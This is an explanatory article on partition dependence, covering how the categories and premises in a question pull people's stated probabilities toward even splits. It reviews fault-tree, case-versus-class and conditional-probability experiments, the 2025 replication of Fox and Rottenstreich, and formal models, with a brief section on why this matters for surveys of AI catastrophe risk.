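# Partition dependence: how the categories and premises in a question shape the probabilities people give

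## What does it mean for a probability to depend on the categories offered?

Partition dependence is the tendency for the probability a person gives an event to change with how the question divides up the possibilities. Psychologists study it as part of judgment under uncertainty, and it matters to anyone who collects probabilities from other people, such as risk analysts and survey writers. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, trace experiments of this general kind back to 1978, when Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked car mechanics why a car might fail to start and found that the answers depended on which parts the question named.

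The usual illustration comes from *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003). Suppose someone asks for the probability "that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week". Most readers will think of two possibilities, that Sunday is hotter and that it isn't, and with nothing else to go on they will lean toward 1/2. If the request is instead for the probability "that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday", it is natural to consider each of the seven days, which gives 1/7. Ties aside, the two wordings describe the same event, but the starting probability is three and a half times as high with the first.

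The claim is only that a person's answer stays closer than it should to whichever number the wording brings to mind, 1/2 or 1/7. Other information still affects the answer, so someone who has heard that a heatwave will arrive on Saturday night will go well above 1/7 under either wording. Fox and Rottenstreich reported this pattern in four studies. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) mostly reproduced it, with weaker effects, in a sample of 603 Americans.

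### The terms

Asking people for probabilities in a structured way is called elicitation. O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues, in *Uncertain Judgements*, define it as extracting expert knowledge about an unknown quantity and expressing it as a probability distribution, a set of probabilities that covers every possible value and adds up to one. Practitioners acknowledge that these probabilities are subjective. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), a paper on statistical method, argues that judgment is necessarily subjective but that people should still exercise it as carefully and objectively as they can.

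A *partition* divides all the possibilities into categories that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The seven days of the week form a partition of the possible answers to "which day will be hottest?", as do "Sunday" and "not Sunday", or "weekend" and "weekday". The seven-day partition is *finer* than the other two because it splits some of their categories into smaller ones. To partition a quantity, somebody has to choose the cut points. In an example from Ding and Feldman, a person who knows nothing about how a competition is scored has to guess the winner's score. The range below 50 is one of two categories in one version of the question (below 50, above 50) and one of three in another (below 50, between 50 and 100, above 100).

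Most lists cannot name everything that might happen, so they end with a *catch-all category* such as "none of the above" or "all other causes". Without one, a list that misses some possibilities is not a partition, and the answers need not add up to 100 percent. The catch-all takes up one line whether it stands for one remaining possibility or several thousand.

The *ignorance prior* is the probability an event gets if every listed category is equally likely, or 1/n for one category out of n. It comes from the principle of insufficient reason, an old rule that *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* describes as assigning equal probabilities to mutually exclusive events when nothing is known about their likelihood. If a contest has ten candidates and nothing is known about any of them, each gets 1/10. The rule requires a list of categories before it can produce a probability,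 a requirement that philosophers have found problematic.

An event may also cover several categories, and then its ignorance prior is the number of categories it covers divided by n. If the categories are the seven days of next week, the ignorance prior that the hottest day will be a weekday is 5/7. If the categories are just "weekday" and "not a weekday", it is 1/2. So a finer list can lower an answer, as it does for Sunday, or raise it, as it does for "a weekday".

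A *case question* suggests two possibilities, that the event happens or that it doesn't, and has an ignorance prior of 1/2. A *class question* presents the event as one of n possibilities of the same kind and has an ignorance prior of 1/n. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav (2004) give rain next Sunday as a typical case, since it will either rain or not, and a particular horse winning a race as a typical class, since the other horses are obvious rivals. They suspect that people default to the two-way split because it is always easy to construct, since any event either will or won't occur.

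*Partition dependence* is the tendency of people's stated probabilities to shift toward the ignorance prior of whichever partition they are offered. If people gave different answers to the two weather questions, but the answers scattered at random or moved away from 1/2 and 1/7, that would be a different kind of inconsistency.

Then there is *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. For events A and B it is

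P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Fox and Levav give an example of how categories can lead people astray. A university department plans to interview three candidates, Ames, Boyd and Clark, in an arbitrary order, and has no view beforehand about who is strongest. After meeting Ames and Clark, the faculty agree that Ames is the stronger of the two. The probability that Ames is the strongest of all three is now 2/3. Before any interviews, Ames had a 1/3 probability of being the strongest and a 1/2 probability of being stronger than Clark. If Ames is the strongest of the three, Ames is also stronger than Clark, so the probability of both is 1/3, and 1/3 divided by 1/2 is 2/3. The tempting mistake is to cross out Clark, count the two remaining candidates, and answer 1/2.

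Counting works too, if one counts rankings instead of candidates. There are six possible rankings of three people, all equally likely at the start. Three of them put Ames above Clark (Ames–Boyd–Clark, Ames–Clark–Boyd and Boyd–Ames–Clark), and Ames comes first in two of those three. The mistake in the tempting answer is to suppose that "Ames is strongest" and "Boyd is strongest" are still equally likely after the news about Clark. Beating Clark is some evidence that Ames is good, which the partition into three candidates is too coarse to show.

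### The standard that the answers fail

The Ames problem has a correct answer, but often there is none that anybody can check. The objection to partition dependence then has to rest on consistency. An event's probability should not change merely because someone has divided the other possibilities differently. This follows the principle theorists call extensionality, that an event's probability should not depend on how the event is worded. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler described the principle as "normatively unassailable but practically unachievable".

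Suppose a person answers 1/2 to the case question about Sunday, and gives the same answer for each of the other six days. Each answer may seem reasonable by itself, but together they add up to 3.5. They should add up to 1, because only one day can be the hottest (again ignoring ties).

Suppose someone will trade at whatever probability the wording suggests. Under the first wording, they would pay $7 for a ticket worth $14 if Sunday is hottest. Under the second, they would sell the same ticket for $2. After both trades they have no ticket and are $5 poorer, whatever the weather does. Ahn and Ergin describe a more realistic version with health insurance. One contract lists a $500 deductible for surgery. Another lists $500 for laminotomy, a type of surgery, and $500 for other surgeries. The cover is effectively identical, but a customer who had not considered laminotomies might pay a higher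 premium for the second contract.

This standard rules out having two probabilities for one event at the same time, on the same information. Meeting it doesn't prove good judgment, since someone who says 1/2 under both wordings is consistent about Sunday but still gives an implausible probability. Whether the information is the same under both wordings is open to argument, because a respondent might take the list itself as a hint from whoever wrote it.

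A medical example illustrates the standard for a list with a catch-all. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors a short description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half saw a list of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw the same list with appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease added. All knew that the patient had only one condition and that their probabilities should total 100 percent.

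"None of the above" on the short list covers the same possibilities as the last four entries on the long list, so its probability should equal the sum of theirs. But its ignorance prior is 1/3, because it is one of three entries, while theirs add up to 2/3, because they are four of six. The doctors' answers differed in the same direction, averaging 50 percent for "none of the above" and a combined 69 percent for the four matching entries.

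### Partition dependence and unpacking

Redelmeier and colleagues attributed their result to the *unpacking effect* rather than to ignorance priors. In the unpacking effect, an event seems likelier when the description names its parts. "Death due to an accident" tends to get a lower probability than "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident", although the two phrases describe the same deaths. The longer phrase may remind people of dangers they had overlooked, or keep those dangers in mind. In the hottest-day example, the wording changes the number of alternatives to Sunday but never breaks Sunday itself into parts. Ahn and Ergin also find it implausible that anyone answering the Sunday question had forgotten about the other days. Partition dependence also predicts the number toward which answers will move, while unpacking predicts only that they will usually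 go up. But Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming untypical parts of a category made it seem less likely.

Both effects could be at work in the doctors' case, because the longer list named diseases and also added lines. Fox and Levav say of their own experiments that the two accounts are not mutually exclusive. To isolate partition dependence, an experiment has to change the number of categories without reminding people of anything they might have forgotten, so days of the week are convenient material.

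### Why it matters for estimates of AI risk

Temperature records can correct the effect of wording on weather forecasts. A forecaster who said every week that Sunday had a 1/2 probability of being the hottest day would soon notice that it was the hottest about one week in seven, and anyone with a few years of records could quickly point out the mistake. As records accumulated, the wording of the question would matter less and less.

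There is no such record for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Nobody can count how often one has followed the arrival of machines more capable than people, and the worst version would leave no chance to try again. O'Hagan and colleagues name the safety of nuclear installations and the risk of terrorist attacks as subjects where expert knowledge is essentially the only source of good information. AI catastrophe seems to be another such subject, arguably with even less past experience to draw on. Because estimates of its probability rest almost entirely on judgment, any distortion in the judgment directly distorts the estimate.

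Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, point out that analysts have considerable discretion in designing procedures for assessing probabilities, and that one of the most popular methods is to specify a set of exclusive and exhaustive events and ask for the probability of each. The calendar supplies the categories for a question about next week's hottest day, but the future of AI has no standard set of categories, so a writer acting in good faith could sensibly divide it in several ways. A questionnaire could ask whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, yes or no, which gives catastrophe an ignorance prior of 1/2. It could instead list five broad outcomes, one of them catastrophic, for an ignorance prior of 1/5. If the writer then split the catastrophic outcome into deliberate misuse and loss of control, two of the six outcomes would be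 catastrophes, and the ignorance prior would be 1/3.

Those three fractions are arithmetic. Experiments have found that people drift toward such fractions, but they used subjects like the weather, and applying the finding to AI researchers who have thought about catastrophe for years is an inference. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, so how well the finding applies here depends largely on how much anyone knows about AI catastrophe.

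A questionnaire can also avoid lists of outcomes. Rearranging the formula for conditional probability shows that the probability of A and B is P(B) multiplied by P(A given B), and the same step works for any number of events. An analyst can therefore break a catastrophe into a *premise chain*, a set of statements that must all be true for it to happen, ask for the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the answers. The analyst can instead ask a single question about the probability of the final outcome, which gives a *direct estimate*. The analyst has as much freedom in choosing the number of premises as in choosing the entries on a list.

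## What did the experiments find, and did they replicate?

To work out how a machine might fail, engineers draw a *fault tree*, a diagram with the failure at the top and its possible causes on branches underneath. Whoever draws the tree decides which causes get their own branch and which go under "all other problems". In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether that decision changes how likely people think each cause is.

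### A car that will not start

The trees in their experiments showed reasons a car might not start, divided into four to eight main branches. One group of experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven: insufficient battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and all other problems. They imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group of mechanics did the same with a *pruned* tree, which lacked three of the named branches.

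Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't change how often cars break down for that reason, so every case from the three missing branches should have moved to "all other problems". Suppose, with invented numbers, that mechanics who saw the full tree put 40 of 100 cases under those three branches and 5 under "all other problems". Mechanics who saw the pruned tree should then put 45 under "all other problems". In the experiment, this category rose by only about half as much as it should have, which would take it to 25 in the example. Because the total is still 100, the other 20 cases go to the remaining branches and make those faults look more common than they do on the full tree. The shortfall was much larger among people who weren't mechanics.

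The two groups of mechanics disagree with each other, but without repair records there is no telling which group was closer to the truth.

Simply counting branches would have produced an even bigger shortfall. Someone who divided the 100 cases equally among the branches of the full tree would put about 14 under "all other problems" and about 43 under the three branches missing from the pruned tree. On the pruned tree, which has four branches, the same person would put 25 under "all other problems", when consistency requires about 57. That increase of 11 is about a quarter of what it should be, while the mechanics' increase was about half of what it should have been. The comparison is rough, because mechanics know that some faults are more common than others and wouldn't start from equal numbers. But it suggests that they were somewhere between counting branches and using what they knew.

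Psychologists call this shortfall *pruning bias*, and later studies found it too. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew the subject well came closer to the right adjustment than people who didn't, but still fell short. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) also found the bias and attributed much of it to people failing to think of causes that weren't listed.

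Fault trees are therefore an imperfect test of partition dependence, for the same reason as the doctors' list of diagnoses. Cutting a branch removes a category, but it also removes a reminder of the possible causes in that category.

### The same event in two wordings

Fox and Rottenstreich avoided this by keeping the event the same and changing only the wording. They ran four studies, the first in two parts, with undergraduates and business students at American universities. Each person saw either case questions or class questions. Their brief paper omits many details, so most of the figures below come from a summary Ding and Feldman pieced together before repeating the work.

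In Study 1a, 94 people gave probabilities for three events they probably knew little about: that the noon temperature at Chicago's O'Hare airport would be higher on Sunday than on any other day of the following week, that the University of Illinois would win the scoring title in a women's lacrosse conference, and that General Motors would gain more than any other stock in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies. The class questions had ignorance priors of 1/7 for the weather and 1/30 for the stock. For lacrosse, Fox and Rottenstreich accepted either 1/10 or 1/11, because the conference was called the "Big Ten" but had eleven teams.

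As predicted, the 41 people who answered case questions gave higher probabilities than the 53 who answered class questions. The paper doesn't report medians for this study, but it does report the share of answers that equaled each ignorance prior. With case questions, 19 percent of answers were 1/2 and 19 percent were 1/n. With class questions, 8 percent were 1/2 and 49 percent were 1/n.

Another possible explanation is that class questions lower every probability estimate, regardless of the ignorance prior, because they bring many other outcomes to mind. In Study 1a the class question always had the lower ignorance prior, so both explanations predict the same result.

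In Study 1b, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people for the probability that the warmest day of the following week would be a weekday. Here the ignorance prior is 1/2 for the case question and 5/7, or 71 percent, for the class question. The class group gave higher probabilities than the case group, averaging 72 percent against 61 percent, which is the opposite of what would be expected if class questions simply lowered answers. In the class group, 55 percent answered 5/7, compared with 23 percent of the case group.

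The 2003 data are weaker than the design. The medians were almost identical, at 71 percent for the class question and 69 percent for the case question, so at least half of the case group answered 69 percent or higher, well above 1/2. The gap between the averages must have come largely from the lower answers in a group of 22 people, where a few individuals can shift the average considerably.

Participants in both of these studies had little relevant knowledge. Fox and Rottenstreich next looked at people who had some. In Study 2, participants who knew the other members of their group estimated the range in which their own score would fall within that group. Ding and Feldman left this study out of their replication because the original paper has almost no information about its methods or results.

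Study 3 concerned a company called ACME that planned to offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants. The 73 participants read part of a recommendation letter that portrayed one applicant, K.T., as cheerful, bright and hardworking, though somewhat set in her ways. They then gave the probability that she would get an offer. The median was 40 percent with the case question and 23 percent with the class question. The share who answered exactly 1/10 was 6 percent with the case question and 28 percent with the class question. So the wording still made a difference when people had some evidence. But in this study 1/10 is both the ignorance prior and the actual rate at which ACME makes offers, which a sensible person would take into account under either wording. The result may therefore partly reflect how easily people overlook a known rate, which is a somewhat different mistake from spreading probability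 evenly over a list.

Study 4 tested whether the effect would appear when participants made a choice instead of stating a probability. They could take $10 for certain or a bet that paid $50 if General Motors had the biggest gain in the index that day. Fox and Rottenstreich paid some participants, selected at random, according to their choices. The bet is worth $25 on average if the probability is 1/2, which makes it attractive, but only about $1.67 if the probability is 1/30. Of the 74 people who saw the bet in case wording, 23 percent took it, compared with 11 percent of the 70 who saw it in class wording. This difference is statistically significant on a one-tailed test, which tests only for a difference in the expected direction, but narrowly misses significance on the more usual two-tailed test.

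All of these samples were small. Ding and Feldman calculated how many people each study would have needed to reliably detect an effect as large as the one it reported. For the probability judgments, Study 1a needed 174 people and had 94, Study 1b needed 71 and had 42, and Study 3 needed 238 and had 73. The bet needed 508 and had 144. When a study is too small, a modest effect reaches significance only if chance exaggerates it, so significant results from small studies tend to be overestimates. Even without a replication, readers of the 2003 paper should have expected the true effects to be smaller than reported.

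### Lists of events and ranges of numbers

Fox and Clemen studied the more formal questions that analysts usually use to collect probabilities, in which people are given a list of possibilities. In the first two of their five studies, they found partition dependence for discrete events, which happen or don't, and for continuous variables, which can take any value in a range. They argue that older explanations of pruning bias, such as forgotten causes, can't fully account for these results.

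The result for continuous variables matters because survey writers have so much discretion in how they divide a range. Suppose a survey writer wants to know when a new bridge will open. One questionnaire could offer four periods: before 2030, 2030 to 2034, 2035 to 2039, and 2040 or later. Another could offer before 2040, 2040 to 2044, 2045 to 2049, and 2050 or later. Both lists are complete and look reasonable. But three of the four periods in the first list end before 2040, so the ignorance prior for an opening before 2040 is 3/4, compared with 1/4 in the second list. If people lean toward spreading probability evenly across the periods, the first questionnaire will produce earlier estimates than the second, even if all respondents have the same opinion about the bridge.

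*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number, and these also depended on the partition. Giving a range could in principle avoid the problem, because someone who knows nothing about a horse race could say that a horse's chance of winning is between 0 and 1, whether the race has three horses or thirty.

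### The 2025 replication

Ding and Feldman repeated Studies 1a, 1b, 3 and 4 as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect any data. This makes it much harder for researchers to try several analyses and report only the one that gives the result they want. In *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, the recommendation that followed peer review, Espinosa (2025) confirms that none of the data existed before the plan was approved.

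The 603 participants were American adults recruited online, with an average age of 43. Ding and Feldman assigned 300 of them to case wording and 303 to class wording, and gave everyone all of the scenarios in random order. They had to replace General Motors, which had left the Dow Jones index, with IBM, and Illinois, which no longer competed in the lacrosse conference, with the University of Michigan. They told everyone that the conference now had seven teams. They also asked each person for the probability that the event would *not* happen, and they didn't pay out on the bet.

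The table gives their results for the five probability questions. An answer counts as "near the class prior" if it is within five percentage points of the ignorance prior for the class question.

| Event | Ignorance prior: case, class | Median: case, class | Answers near the class prior: case, class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50%, 14% | 23.75%, 15% | 34%, 48% |
| Michigan wins the scoring title | 50%, 14% | 20%, 15% | 41%, 50% |
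| IBM has the biggest gain in the index | 50%, 3% | 10%, 5% | 41%, 41% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 60%, 71% | 23%, 41% |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50%, 10% | 70%, 50% | 16%, 30% |

All five medians differ in the predicted direction, including the one for weekdays, where the class question is predicted to get higher answers. The weekday result is convincing this time because the medians are 11 points apart, with about 300 people in each group, and chance would very rarely produce such a difference. So the most important control in the original paper now has much better support than it had in 2003.

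The job offer result was about equally strong, though people were more optimistic about K.T. than the students had been. Both medians were at or above 50 percent, so the case question can't have worked by pulling people down to 1/2. Only 5 percent of the case group gave an answer near 1/2. The clearer change was that answers near 1/10 were almost twice as common with the class question.

The evidence is weaker for the other three. Ding and Feldman found an effect for the weather question on every test they ran. For the lacrosse question, they found one when they compared the ranks of the answers, but not when they compared the averages, which were 28 percent with the case question and 25 percent with the class question. For the IBM question, they found no reliable difference on any of their main tests, and 41 percent of people in each group answered near 1/30.

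The questions about events not happening gave similar results. For example, the median probability that Sunday would not be the hottest day was 72 percent with the case question and 85 percent with the class question, while for IBM both medians were 90 percent. The probabilities people gave for an event happening and not happening mostly added up to about 100 percent. Their answers were therefore mostly consistent within each wording, but this did not reduce the difference between the two wordings.

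If everyone had answered with the ignorance prior, the two groups' averages would have been 36 percentage points apart on whether Sunday would be hottest. They were about 5 points apart. The gap was 10 points rather than 21 for the weekday question, and 12 rather than 40 for the job offer. People clearly weren't just counting categories, but an effect of that size could still matter a good deal in a survey.

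Ding and Feldman compared their results with the originals using standardized effect sizes. For the probability answers, this is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The weather effect fell from 0.55 to 0.25, and the weekday effect from 0.87 to 0.48. The job offer effect was 0.40, consistent with the original 0.47. Ding and Feldman made eleven comparisons, some using averages and others using the share of people who gave a particular answer or took the bet. One result matched the original, seven were in the same direction but smaller, and three showed no reliable effect. The original figures are approximate, partly because they had to reconstruct some of them from incomplete statistics, but an overall decline is expected when small studies are repeated.

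Ding and Feldman call the replication "mostly successful". Their plan required three of the four studies to succeed, and they counted Studies 1a, 1b and 3 as successes. But they hadn't specified in advance how to count Study 1a if only some of its three questions worked. After seeing the data, they decided that two out of three was enough, and they reported this as a departure from the plan. Without that decision, only two of the four studies would have succeeded, which counts as mixed under their own rule. A replication atlas from FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research, lists the outcome as "mixed". The individual results are more useful than either label. Four of the six tests gave at least some support, two of them strong support, and both failures were about the stock market.

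### The stock question and the bet

The betting result from Study 4 did not replicate. With case wording, 21.0 percent of people chose the bet over a certain $10, compared with 23.8 percent with class wording. This small difference is opposite to the predicted direction and could easily be due to chance.

The bet wasn't a fair test of whether partition dependence affects what people do as well as the probabilities they state. It was about IBM having the biggest gain in the index, and the wording had no reliable effect on the stated probability of that event. If the wording didn't change how likely people thought the event was, there is no reason for it to change how many of them would bet on it. A referee whose report appears alongside Espinosa's recommendation suggested that the result points to a difference between choices and other ways of measuring beliefs, but a fair test of that would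 use an event like the weekday one, where the wording does change the probabilities.

Ding and Feldman suggest that financial judgments may work differently from everyday ones, but they tested only one financial event. They also found a hint that the order of the questions mattered. Among people who got the IBM probability question first, the average estimates were 22 percent with the case question and 14 percent with the class question. There was no sign of a difference among everyone else. Only one of the two tests on the people who saw it first passed the strict threshold they had set for this analysis, and they concluded that any influence of order was probably very small. Still, their participants answered a series of similar questions, which may have made some of them think about the number of rivals regardless of the wording.

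Experiments on other kinds of choice have had mixed results too. Ding and Feldman describe one in which Fox, Ratner and Lieb let people pick candies from three bowls containing four types in total. People spread their choices over the bowls as well as the types, so how the candies were grouped affected what they took. Reichelson and colleagues tried this with children and adults and found no such effect, but Li and Feldman later replicated the original paper. Dividing up a selection is only loosely related to judging a probability, because a liking for variety could lead someone to take a candy from every bowl but gives them no reason to think an event is more likely.

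### People bring their own partitions

The case question about Sunday is two-way, so it would be expected to draw answers near 1/2. Ding and Feldman found that only 19 percent of the people who saw it answered near 1/2, while 34 percent answered near 1/7, the answer that the seven-way question suggests. The remaining 47 percent weren't near either number.

The most likely explanation is that people already know a week has seven days, so they can construct that partition themselves, and some do so even when the wording suggests a simpler one. In Study 1a in 2003, people who saw the case questions already answered 1/n as often as 1/2. Some people in the replication may have arrived near 1/7 in another way, since any answer from about 9 to 19 percent counted as near 1/7. But there is no obvious reason for so many to give such answers by chance.

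The reverse was less common, with 11 percent of people answering near 1/2 to the class question about Sunday. Class wording reliably increased the number of answers near the class prior on four of the five questions, while case wording reliably increased the number near 1/2 on only two, both about the weather. Ding and Feldman tentatively suggest that this is because the class answers agree better with standard probability theory. That seems right for these questions. Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather has a good reason to treat the seven days alike, and no comparable reason to think that Sunday is as likely to be the hottest day as all the others combined.

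So the number of categories in a question isn't always the number that people have in mind when they answer it. This could help explain why some effects were so weak. Ding and Feldman told everyone that there were seven lacrosse teams, so even people with the case question knew the seven-way partition, and 41 percent of them answered near 1/7. But this can't be the whole explanation, because everyone also knew that ACME would hire 10 of its 100 applicants, and the wording of that question still moved the median by 20 points.

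## How do the listed categories get into the judgment?

Most typical answers in these experiments fell between the ignorance prior and what people probably believed. Fox and Clemen suggest that a person assigning probabilities to a list begins by treating all the entries as equally likely, then adjusts the numbers for what they know about how the entries differ, but doesn't adjust them enough. Fox and Clemen offer this as a surmise, because you can't tell from an answer between two numbers which one the person started from. Someone could also begin with their own belief and drift toward an even split.

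### A formula for the pull

The account is easier to state exactly in log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 5 percent means odds of 5/95, or 1 to 19. The *log odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 1/2 has log odds of zero, 5 percent has about −2.94, and 95 percent has about +2.94. This scale suits unlikely events because a drop from 2 percent to 1 percent roughly halves the odds and so changes the log odds a lot, while a drop from 50 to 49 percent hardly changes them.

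The model is then

log odds of the answer = λ × log odds of the belief + (1 − λ) × log odds of the ignorance prior.

The *weight on belief*, λ (lambda), is a number from 0 to 1. If it is 1, people report exactly what they believe and the list has no influence. If it is 0, they report the ignorance prior.

In an invented example, a person believes that an event has a probability of 5 percent and has a λ of 0.6. In a two-way question, the ignorance prior is 1/2 and its log odds are zero, so the log odds of the answer are 0.6 × −2.94, or −1.77, a probability of about 14.6 percent. On a list of five, the ignorance prior is 1/5 and its log odds are −1.39. Adding 0.4 times that number to −1.77 gives −2.32, or about 8.9 percent. On a list of ten, the answer is about 6.6 percent. The same belief therefore produces an answer more than twice as high in the two-way question as on the list of ten.

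A long list can also push the answer down. On a list of 20, the ignorance prior is 5 percent, the same as the person's belief, so they would answer 5 percent. On a list of 100, the prior is 1 percent, and they would answer about 2.6 percent.

Fox and Levav give the published form of the model, which Fox and Rottenstreich proposed as a refinement of support theory. In support theory, a person sees a certain strength of evidence, or support, for each hypothesis. The odds they give a hypothesis are its support divided by the support for the alternative. The refined version is

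odds of the answer = (n₁/n₂)^(1 − λ) × (s₁/s₂)^λ.

Here n₁ is the number of categories in which the event happens and n₂ is the number in which it doesn't. The support for each side is s₁ and s₂. For Sunday in the seven-day partition, n₁ is 1 and n₂ is 6. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives the simpler formula, except that the simpler formula has "belief" where this one has the balance of support.

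That replacement leaves out two complications. Support may depend on the wording, for example because a longer description reminds people of more evidence, whereas the simpler formula uses a belief that is fixed before anyone asks the question. Also, n₁ and n₂ count the categories a person has in mind, which may differ from the ones on the page.

Both versions also apply to one event at a time, so the results for a whole list may not add up to 100 percent. If the person in the illustration splits the remaining 95 percent evenly among the other four entries in the five-way list, the formula gives five probabilities that total about 97.7 percent.

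The formula can also be used to estimate λ. If two groups have the same beliefs but see different partitions, subtracting one group's log odds from the other's cancels the belief term and leaves 1 − λ times the difference between the log odds of the two ignorance priors. Ding and Feldman's medians give a λ of about 0.68 for the Sunday question, 0.61 for the job offer and 0.47 for the weekday question, so the 0.6 in the illustration is at least realistic. The lacrosse and stock questions give about 0.8, but the evidence of any effect there was weak. These estimates assume that everyone adopted the partition the wording suggested. Since many people probably didn't, λ may be lower among those who did.

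### Crossing out and counting

Fox and Levav propose a more detailed account, *partition–edit–count*, of how people judge conditional probabilities. People divide the possibilities into events that seem interchangeable, remove the ones that new information rules out, and count what is left. This is how people arrive at the tempting wrong answer about Ames, Boyd and Clark.

One of their problems, which they gave to 68 business students, shows how the result depends on the partition. Three companies each have two managers. Both are strong at Company A, one is strong and one is weak at Company B, and both are weak at Company C. At lunch you sit next to Katherine, who works for one of these companies, and conclude that she is a strong manager. Half the students estimated the probability that the other manager from her company is also strong.

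This wording makes it natural to divide the possibilities by company. Katherine can't work for Company C, so the student crosses it out. Only one of the two remaining companies has a second strong manager, so the answer seems to be 1/2. But Company A is twice as likely as Company B, because it has two strong managers who could be Katherine and Company B has only one.

The other students read that Katherine was one of six managers and estimated the probability that she was one of the two strong managers from Company A. This wording makes it natural to start with six people. Crossing out the three weak managers leaves three strong ones, two of them at Company A, so the correct answer is 2/3. With the manager wording, 43 percent of students answered 2/3, compared with 9 percent with the company wording, and 20 percent answered 1/2, compared with 64 percent.

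A card game tested the crossing out separately. An experimenter shuffled five cards, one of them an ace, and dealt two to the participant and three to himself. He looked at his own cards and turned up none, one or two that weren't the ace. The participant then estimated the probability that the ace was among the experimenter's face-down cards. The correct answer is always 3/5, because he knows whether he has the ace and can find two other cards to show either way. The median answers were 3/5 when he turned up no cards, 1/2 when he turned up one and 1/3 when he turned up two. People would get these fractions by removing the exposed cards and counting how many of the rest were his, which gives three of five, two of four and one of three.

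In a follow-up, the experimenter either turned two cards over or only pointed to them and said that they weren't the ace. The information was the same, but 8 percent of people answered correctly when he turned the cards over and 26 percent did when he pointed. People apparently found it easier to dismiss a card when they could see its face.

Fox and Levav also asked business students who had recently studied probability to explain their answers to three similar puzzles. Sixty percent described a way of dividing up the possibilities. Of these, 70 percent gave the answer that crossing out and counting would produce within the partition they described, and another 22 percent gave the answer they would get if they forgot to cross anything out. These explanations are more direct evidence of how people reason than their numerical answers alone. But the students wrote them informally instead of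 reporting their thoughts as they worked, and Fox and Levav call the analysis preliminary.

These puzzles contain little information besides the categories, so Fox and Levav treat λ as zero. To see what happens when people have other information, they asked 71 students about two baseball games between the Los Angeles Dodgers and the New York Mets. The Dodgers had the better record and were playing at home. Some students estimated the probability that the Dodgers would win both games, assuming they won at least one. The others made the same estimate, assuming that the Dodgers did not lose both Saturday's game and Sunday's game.

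The two wordings state the same assumption, but the first suggests two possibilities, that the Dodgers win both games or that they don't. The second suggests three: they win both, they win only on Saturday, or they win only on Sunday. In the published formula, n₁/n₂ is 1/1 for the first wording and 1/2 for the second, which pulls answers toward 1/2 for the first and 1/3 for the second. As expected, the second group gave lower answers. In that group, 35 percent of students gave a probability of at least 25 percent but less than 50, compared with 11 percent in the first group.

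Most students weren't just counting, though. Only 35 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second answered exactly 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, compared with 93 percent on a similar puzzle with no evidence to weigh. The second wording might also have brought to mind ways the teams could win one game each. Fox and Levav say more research would be needed to separate this from the effect of the partition.

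### A weight for every entry

The economists Ahn and Ergin have a model that doesn't need a starting point. A person attaches a weight to every event that could appear on a list. The probability they give an entry is its weight divided by the total weight of all the entries:

probability of entry E = weight of E / sum of the weights of all listed entries.

Ahn and Ergin illustrate this with a mistake by the mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who argued that the probability of getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin is 2/3. He listed three possibilities: heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads. He considered them equally likely, in effect giving each a weight of 1. If he had split "heads on the first toss" into heads–heads and heads–tails, and given each of the four resulting entries a weight of 1, he would have got the right answer, 3/4.

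In this model, the answer changes because the two parts have a total weight of 2, while the whole event had a weight of only 1. If an event's weight always equaled the sum of its parts' weights, every list would give the same probability and there would be no partition dependence.

This model also reproduces the earlier illustration if each entry's weight is the person's belief in it raised to the power λ, with λ again at 0.6. An event with a belief of 5 percent then weighs 0.1657. In a two-way question, the alternative has a belief of 95 percent and weighs 0.9697, so the answer is 0.1657 divided by 1.1354, or 14.6 percent. If the 95 percent is spread evenly over four entries, each weighs 0.4221, and the answer is 8.9 percent. These answers match those from the log-odds formula, and the answers for the whole list now add up to 100 percent.

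This is one special case. Ahn and Ergin don't assume particular weights, and want to infer them from a person's choices between bets or contracts. Their model can therefore fit a wider range of behavior than the log-odds formula, but it can't predict how far an answer will move until someone has measured the weights.

Ahn and Ergin also assume that someone comparing two health plans bears in mind every contingency that either plan mentions. If lists work by reminding people of possibilities, people can't undo the reminder, so each new list can only make a person's partition finer. If a survey then asked the same people the same question with several different lists, earlier lists could affect every answer after the first.

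### Forgotten causes, unclear categories and empty lines

Fox and Clemen considered three older explanations of pruning bias and concluded that none fully accounts for partition dependence. The best known is availability, the idea that people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Availability fits the mechanics' fault trees and the doctors' diagnoses well, because naming a cause brings it to mind. It doesn't fit the question about the hottest day, because people don't need to be reminded of the days of the week.

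It also does not easily explain an experiment by See, Fox and Rottenstreich, which Fox and Levav describe. People watched colored shapes flash on a screen and then judged how probable a particular color or shape was. There were two colors and four shapes. Even when black objects and triangles had appeared equally often, answers were biased toward 1/2 for black and 1/4 for triangles. The participants had just seen all the colors and shapes, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

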